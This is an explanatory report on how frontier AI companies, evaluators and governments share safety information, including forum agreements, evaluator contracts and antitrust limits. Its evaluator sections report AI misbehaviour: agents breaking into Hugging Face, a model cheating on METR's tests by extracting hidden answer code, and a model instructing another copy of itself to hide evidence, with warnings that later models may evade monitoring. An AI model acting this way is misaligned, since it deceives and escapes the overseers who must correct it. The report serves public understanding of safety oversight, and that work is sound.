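Most of these ties exist because two companies made the same promise to someone else. Under the Accord, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. A company could do all this without telling another signatory anything.

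The Paris call comes closer to an exchange. Its signatories commit to sharing information and giving early warning, and recognise the value of AI companies promptly telling each other about serious incidents. But they agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for this would help. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the declaration as non-binding and quotes the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau, who expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up.

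Two of the bodies, the FMF and the Open Secure AI Alliance, exist at least partly so that companies can share safety knowledge or tools with each other. If only these two count, the four-company core disappears, leaving a tight group of six and a loose group of more than a hundred. Microsoft is the only company known to belong to both. This picture is probably more useful for working out where a warning could travel. Within the FMF, membership alone gives no reason to place Anthropic or OpenAI nearer the centre than Amazon.

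It is uncertain how much the alliance's members share. When asked whether the alliance was merely symbolic, Nvidia's representative pointed to the number of participants but conceded that market pressures would lead some to ask whether sharing was best for their company. OpenAI and Google were among more than 200 companies that signed the open letter that led to the alliance, but neither joined.

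The planned Authority would be a stronger tie than a declaration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares it to FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, and cites reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. The three founders would have to discuss their methods in some detail to write these standards.

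The Authority's membership rules will decide whether it strengthens ties within the core or brings in more developers. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the planners have not settled who can join, and that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be part of the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry worry that the Authority could become a barrier to entry that keeps competitors out of standard-setting. If Meta stays outside, the weight of its tie to each founder remains at 0.40, the weights of the founders' ties to one another rise to at least 0.90, and the core becomes the three founders.

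### Joint papers and shares of safety research

Joint papers could show whether companies that sign the same statements also work together, but nobody seems to have published a count of the safety papers each pair of companies has written together. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by field, and Bucknall and colleagues looked at countries.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* sorts 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by employer. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and come from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. These data can show each company's share of published safety research, but a company could publish a large share without any outside co-authors. The five companies were also chosen in advance, so the study can't show whether they form a group apart from other developers.

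Some individual papers do have authors from more than one company. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should preserve the ability to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It has about 40 authors, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. In a raw projection it creates about 780 ties between people and connects all four companies, the same four as in the membership table. But it is a position paper, so writing it did not require disclosing an unfixed flaw in any company's model, and several of its authors work for universities and outside testers. It shows that safety researchers at the four companies know each other and agree on one priority.

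### Cloud contracts and investments

Commercial ties produce a different pattern. In April 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *AI Foundation Models: Update paper*, counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The regulator was examining whether a few large firms could shape the market through their partners. Its count shows that these six are hubs, but not that they form a core, because many of the ties run from one of them to a smaller developer.

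At that time, the two best-known independent developers had separate backers. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, while Amazon and Google had done the same for Anthropic. Three of the six possible ties between these cloud companies and developers existed, and the other three formed in 2025. OpenAI began using Google's cloud and in November signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. That month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft.

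All six possible ties between cloud companies and developers therefore exist, and the separate camps of 2024 have merged into one network. It still differs from a textbook core because these contracts and investments account for only six of the ten possible ties among the five companies. The contracts connect suppliers with customers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have little reason to buy computing power from each other. Amazon and Microsoft, which the Accord leaves out, are central to this network, but Meta, which builds its own data centres, is not.

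Such contracts can provide information as well as money and computing power. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 report by the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Using documents that the agency had ordered the companies to hand over, it found that the partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lack. A cloud company that serves two competing developers might therefore learn of the same weakness in both developers' models before either knows that the other's model has it. The confidentiality terms in each contract would determine whether it could tell them.

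## What do AI companies tell one another?

Membership lists help identify developers that could exchange warnings. There is much less evidence of what they have told one another, and most of it comes from the companies themselves or unnamed sources.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The clearest case is the agreement that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum explains in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that it spent the previous year working with the members' experts and lawyers on what they could share and what legal protection they needed. It had also tried smaller exchanges, helping to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse. The Forum doesn't say whether the notices went out before publication, when they would have been most useful.

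The agreement covers three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Likely attackers, methods of attack, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, acting autonomously |

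Some incidents would qualify, although incidents are not a separate category. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 involved both hacking and autonomy. Evidence that a model discriminates against job applicants would not qualify, however serious the problem.

Recipients may use the information only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, finding flaws in their own systems, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, developing models safely, doing safety research, and writing internal safety policies. These limits are meant to stop a member from exploiting a competitor's disclosures commercially, but safety uses are hard to separate from commercial ones. For instance, the agreement allows a company to train its model to close a known safety gap, and a model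 that resists jailbreaks is also easier to sell to a bank.

The Forum describes the exchange as secure and confidential, with protection for intellectual property. It doesn't explain in its public accounts whether a recipient may pass a warning on to a contractor, a cloud customer or a government. The agreement is voluntary. Members are eligible to receive warnings but apparently aren't entitled to any particular one.

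In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that the exchange had supported members' efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that can have a legitimate or harmful purpose. In May it called the first year's results promising and credited the exchange with concrete improvements across member firms, but did not describe any of them.

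These results are self-reported, and the Forum's announcement, update and brief don't include a count of items shared. Six firms have 30 possible one-way ties between them, since each can send information to five others. The Forum's claims would be accurate whether warnings had passed along all 30 ties or two members had done nearly all the sending. The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, but it could publish the number of items in each category, the number of members that sent any, and the typical delay between discovery and sharing without helping attackers much.

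In February the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement. Its overview page, *FMF Information Sharing*, listed no later news at the end of June 2026, so as far as the public record shows, the pilot had not begun by then.

The May brief defends the agreement's narrow scope. If a sharing scheme's mandate is vague, participants may receive many warnings they can't use, while the people who need a particular warning never get it because nobody has made them responsible for receiving it. This is a good argument for limiting the topics and naming the right team at each company, but a weaker one for limiting the exchange to six companies, since a jailbreak that works on a member's model may work just as well on Mistral's or SpaceXAI's.

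### Sharing information about copying

One of the few exchanges known in any detail had a strong commercial motive. In April 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which often costs far less than building a comparable model from scratch. Developers routinely do this with their own models. It becomes adversarial when someone copies another company's model in breach of its terms of service.

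The companies wanted to detect copying more effectively, identify those responsible and stop them. Most of the account comes from unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

One argument for this exchange is that a copied model may have some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, such as limits on helping someone create a deadly pathogen. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, and they couldn't withdraw a copy once its weights were public. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities this way.

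The commercial case is at least as strong. Imitations can undercut the originals on price, and US officials reportedly estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. The companies would want to stop even a perfectly safe copy, because it would take customers from them. The three companies had not published evidence of how much Chinese models rely on distillation. The main motive was therefore probably commercial, though the exchange could still make the public somewhat safer. Outsiders could judge the motive better if they knew which cases the companies shared first. Sharing cases of customers collecting answers about virology first would suggest a safety motive, while starting with ordinary programming answers would suggest a commercial one.

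The exchange is also only weak evidence that companies are equally open about their own failures. A company that reports a jailbreak reveals a flaw in its own product to its main competitors, whereas reporting a copier exposes someone else's misconduct, which all the recipients have an interest in stopping.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company accessed the other's models through the API that customers use, but the companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They did not share model weights or training data.

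Anthropic and OpenAI both published their findings on 27 August 2025. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models in most of its tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they gave fewer false answers than o3 and o4-mini, which answered more questions. It also found that the Claude models were worse than o3 at resisting jailbreaks.

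Each company published unflattering results about its own models as well as its competitor's, which makes the exercise more credible than a company's report on itself. But all the models were already on sale, so neither company had to reveal what it was about to release. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 before the results came out. A warning about an unreleased model would have been more useful and much more commercially sensitive.

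Researchers at both companies said they were interested in further tests, but it is unclear whether they have run any. The 2025 results are weak evidence about the models the companies sell now.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance has far more members than the FMF and so far seems to exchange mostly software. It began on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Besides technology companies, it includes large users of AI such as BlackRock and Visa.

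At a security conference in August, members described the code they were contributing. Microsoft offered PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, and Palo Alto Networks brought two tools, Agent Guard and Agent Watch. Okta contributed a way to establish AI agents' identities, and Red Hat contributed a project that turns written policies into controls on running software. Amazon supplied a language for writing rules about who may do what, and a toolkit for building agents. Amazon, like Microsoft, therefore appears to belong to both the alliance and the FMF.

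Such tools can help a company without a safety team. But a company that contributes one isn't warning others of a danger, and it reveals little about its own weaknesses. Microsoft had already released PyRIT to the public in 2024.

The alliance has also proposed a channel for warnings, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Organisations would use it to confidentially report AI security incidents, misbehaviour by agents and near misses. The alliance would analyse the reports, notify those affected and point out recurring failures among its members. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. In August the proposal was still a draft open for public comment, so it is evidence only of what members might exchange.

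Unlike the FMF agreement, SAFE would explicitly cover incidents and near misses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are not in the alliance, but it could still learn of attacks by their models because victims can report them, as Hugging Face could have done in July. The alliance would still lack the developers' own accounts, including reports of near misses inside their test systems that no outsider notices.

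Confidentiality is also harder to maintain in a large group. Nvidia's representative told Tech.eu that the Linux Foundation vets applicants because there were some companies and organisations "you may not want to be part of this". Vetting may keep out obvious attackers, but it does much less to persuade a bank to describe a recent break-in to a group that includes its competitors. SAFE would therefore probably have to remove identifying details before sharing most of what it learned.

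### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing a body of their own, the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI, since the same month. etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports that their working group had met several times by 14 September, most recently the week before. The three companies also founded the FMF with Microsoft.

They first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan says that plan failed because a draft executive order lacked support within the Trump administration. 李 adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

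The Authority would set the standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, and work out how to put earlier voluntary promises into practice. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests advanced models, but some in the group doubted that it had enough resources. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the outside evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Some of the candidates had not yet been approached.

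The rules on incident reports matter most for safety information. If reports go only to the Authority's staff, the staff could spot a pattern across companies without showing any company its competitors' failures. If members can also read them, the founders would learn about one another's incidents sooner. None of the published plans settles who could read the reports, or what the Authority could do to a company that fails to report.

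The planners expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments. The Authority's standards could still apply to them later if their models became capable enough, and the Authority would decide how to measure capability.

One news aggregator claimed that the Authority had launched, but as of early December 2026 neither the three companies nor any established news outlet appeared to have confirmed this.

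### What competition law allows

Competition law gives companies a reason to limit what they tell one another. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without weighing their benefits. They judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", comparing its harm to competition with its benefits.

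According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and threat sharing lawful under the rule of reason. The firm thinks the same rule is a weak defence for an agreement to slow development, because agreements between competitors to produce less are close to the core of what antitrust law forbids.

The closest official guidance is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the two agencies thought properly designed sharing of technical information, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. They distinguished technical information from information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. The table, which is not legal advice, roughly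 applies that distinction to four things one AI developer might tell another.

| What the developer discloses | Likely concern |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak and the filter that blocks it | Low: close to the technical information in the 2014 statement |
| The name of a customer suspected of copying its model | Moderate: it identifies a customer, and competitors might jointly refuse to serve it |
| A dangerous ability of a model it has not released | Moderate: it may reveal the company's plans |
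| An offer to delay its next model if the other does the same | High: it proposes a limit on competition |

Warnings about unreleased models are the hardest case, since they may give other developers the most time to prepare but can also reveal how far a company has progressed. The FMF agreement covers capabilities of concern, so the Forum's lawyers presumably found a way to share at least some of these warnings. But the people who described the copying exchange to reporters said it remained limited because the companies were unsure what they could lawfully share.

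On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of the most advanced models. He wanted the government to mediate discussions between developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting work. A few days later OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

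Current and former enforcers mostly agree that companies can cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to lead the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, the current head of the antitrust division, said on 17 September that the government was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance. He offered to meet any developer with concerns, but none had asked for a meeting.

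By 7 October, however, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The exemption would go well beyond the waiver for conversations that Amodei had proposed. The debate was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether coordinated delays should count as ordinary safety cooperation or need special protection.

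Companies that want more certainty can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Existing laws also protect some joint research, though Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that this protection is only partial for agreements to slow development. Updated guidance would probably be enough for sharing information about jailbreaks and threats. It could state, for example, whether a developer may warn others about an unreleased model's abilities if the warning omits the release date.

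Reassurance from officials does not prevent private lawsuits. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and that the other companies' leaders accepted it in public posts the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, for instance, wrote "Dario is right". The plaintiffs claim that the resulting slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

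The plaintiffs object to joint restraint, not to the exchange of warnings. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety reasons, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. A ruling in their favour might therefore not affect the FMF agreement. It could still make company lawyers more cautious about any meeting where competitors discuss both a dangerous capability and what to do about it.

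The court has not decided whether the posts amounted to an agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). In November the judge refused to allow the separation (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026).

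## What do outside evaluators learn, and whom may they tell?

AI companies show outside evaluators things they would not show a competitor. An evaluator may study a model before its release, test it without its safeguards, and read internal reports on how it has misbehaved. Several evaluators work with more than one developer, so they link competitors on a map of testing contracts, but those contracts mostly forbid them from passing warnings between developers.

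### Who tests whose models

No public register lists these relationships. The table combines statements by developers and evaluators with press reports, mostly from 2025 and 2026. "Yes" means the evaluator has tested a model or reviewed evidence from inside the company. "Agreed" means only an agreement or a grant of access is on record.

| Evaluator | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI | SpaceXAI | Developers |
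|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Agreed | 5 |
| CAISI | Yes | Agreed | – | Agreed | Yes | Agreed | 5 |
| Irregular | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | 4 |
| UK AISI | Yes | – | – | Agreed | Yes | – | 3 |
| Apollo Research | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | 1 |
| Redwood Research | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | 1 |
| Transluce | – | – | – | – | Agreed | – | 1 |
| Goodfire | – | – | – | – | Agreed | – | 1 |
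| Epoch AI | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| SecureBio | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Agreed | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Evaluators | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 24 ties |

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures what AI models can do and what could go wrong. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a study it published in May 2026, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Featured Research* adds xAI, now SpaceXAI, to the companies that have given it access. The US centre, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 and renegotiated their terms. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with UK AISI (Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from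 Google, Microsoft, xAI*). Anthropic has said that the US government tested Fable before its launch, and the table assumes that CAISI did the testing.

Four evaluators hold 17 of the 24 ties and are clearly hubs. CAISI's position is the least certain of the four. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May but didn't say whose models they covered. If only known tests count, it has ties to two developers instead of five, while METR and Irregular have four each.

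The table is also closer to a textbook core-periphery structure than the membership lists are. The four hubs have all eight possible ties to the two best-connected developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and nine of 16 possible ties to the other four developers. The seven smaller evaluators have seven of 14 possible ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, and none of the 28 possible ties to the other four.

This pattern may partly reflect which evaluators have been made public. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced many of theirs, and a small firm that tests Google's models without saying so would be missing from the table. But OpenAI probably does have the most evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied external testing.

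### What access means

Evaluators can learn different things about the same model if they receive different versions of it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says that outside testers of its o3 model had early versions as well as the final candidates for launch. Testing an early version leaves more time to fix flaws, but that version may behave differently from the one customers use.

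What outside evaluators learn also depends on whether a model's safeguards are on. Developers often provide models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, and OpenAI (2026) says that some outside cyber tests also use lowered safeguards to measure a model's underlying capability. Such a test shows what someone could do with the model after getting past its safeguards, but measuring how hard they are to get past requires a test with them on.

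METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates how much an evaluator may need beyond the model itself. METR (2026) received the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

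METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

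OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. But it warned that later models might become better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, and that ordinary tests before release could not rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to internal systems.

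The time evaluators get also varies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated on site. They initially had two days, and later visits brought the total to six (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

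Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, for a separate study of how fast the company's research is accelerating. That is about 140 working days, compared with at most 18 on site at OpenAI. The tasks were different, and the OpenAI team could also work off site, but that team had far less opportunity to ask follow-up questions.

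Longer access doesn't solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, added that tests of several AI agents working together have more sources of variation than tests of a single model.

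### Information comes in from five companies

Five developers have given METR access, so its in-degree is five. If METR could tell each of them what it had learned from the others, it would provide 20 one-way routes for information between competitors. Confidentiality agreements prevent this. Competitors can therefore learn what METR found only through publications, which reach them at the same time as everyone else and contain only what the developer allows.

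For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. Both sides understood informally that the teams would check for confidential information, not approve METR's conclusions, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR cautioned the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

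These terms don't seem unusual. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the developer's consent (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). In principles for assessors published in September 2026, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before a report comes out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a flaw attackers could exploit, but another developer with the same flaw may also have to wait for the report unless the evaluator has permission to warn it separately.

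Evaluators don't necessarily share information internally either. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, covering its relationships with developers as well as what developers tell it. METR's newer team at Anthropic works separately from its colleagues, and even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see its work (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). A network that shows METR as one node may therefore overstate what any one person there knows.

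Developers want these barriers because evaluators also work for their competitors. Anthropic normally withholds the architecture of its models from METR for this reason. According to Reuters, negotiators have also discussed having company staff watch evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a bar would reduce leaks of trade secrets, but it would also make it less likely that anyone notices the same dangerous behaviour at two companies.

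Evaluators can probably still apply general lessons from one developer's model to another's. A researcher who has seen one model steal the answers to a test will check the next developer's model for the same behavior, and need not reveal where the idea came from. These lessons are as hard to trace as the know-how that staff take with them when they change jobs.

### Conclusions without the evidence

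In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The safety argument is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up research would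 probably spread the risks METR was studying. But Anthropic would have wanted to keep those details from competitors anyway, and readers can't tell which reason mattered more for any given redaction.

METR may at least say that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depends on it. It has also published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. After reviewing the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). The terms therefore leave room for criticism, though METR chose to accept them and another evaluator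 might be less willing to criticize.

### When the evaluator is a government

CAISI can share information within the US government. Its agreements support testing in classified settings and allow evaluators from across government to take part in tests. Officials also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. A developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model can therefore expect several agencies to learn about the model's capabilities.

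The White House may also learn the results. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting makes it harder for developers to know who will see their results.

The public knows little about the rules. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

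It is also unclear what a private evaluator may tell a government about an alarming discovery. METR's note on its agreement with OpenAI mentions no exception for governments. Without such an exception, an evaluator might have to persuade the developer to report the discovery.

### Embedded evaluators

In his 12 September essay on slowing development, Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators inside Anthropic and give them access comparable to an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and ask staff about it, whereas most earlier evaluators had examined a nearly finished model from outside.

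Publication rights caused an early dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic had reportedly softened its position by 8 October.

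A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. The table compares arrangements whose publication terms are at least partly known.

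| Evaluator and host | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff, without customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, model architecture | Needs no approval; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly question them |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
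| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and safety documents | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

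Apollo has the most time of OpenAI's four evaluators, with a team of six working for four months. Transluce has six weeks, and it and OpenAI intend to add about eight more in early 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

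The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo is also limited in what it can publish from conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know that a gap exists.

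OpenAI staff may be reluctant to speak to outside evaluators at all. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can contact the evaluators, but the evaluators must then involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). In October OpenAI had dismissed three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, but whichever account is right, the dismissals give staff a reason to hesitate before telling an evaluator about a problem.

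NPR also quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Her objection is fair, because an "employee" who can't read colleagues' messages to each other would miss much of what goes on. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The programme is a real improvement on six days on site but falls well short of what Altman promised.

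Anthropic's arrangements also have weaknesses. The first embedded evaluator it named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a condition Faculty seems not to meet. METR, by contrast, accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models.

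### Consortia and joint tests

Large evaluation groups share methods more widely than results. In February 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, launched an AI safety consortium with more than 200 members, including developers, universities and civil society groups. The members worked together on testing guidance. CAISI gets access to unreleased models through its separate agreements with developers, so a university in the consortium has no evident right to see what CAISI finds.

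MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that produces benchmarks, publishes more of its results but covers less sensitive topics. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, grades chatbots' answers to about 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard. Staff of technology companies helped design it, but MLCommons kept the test prompts from the developers whose models it graded. Anyone can compare the published grades, but a developer can't learn from them which prompts defeated a competitor's safeguards or whether those prompts would work on its own model.

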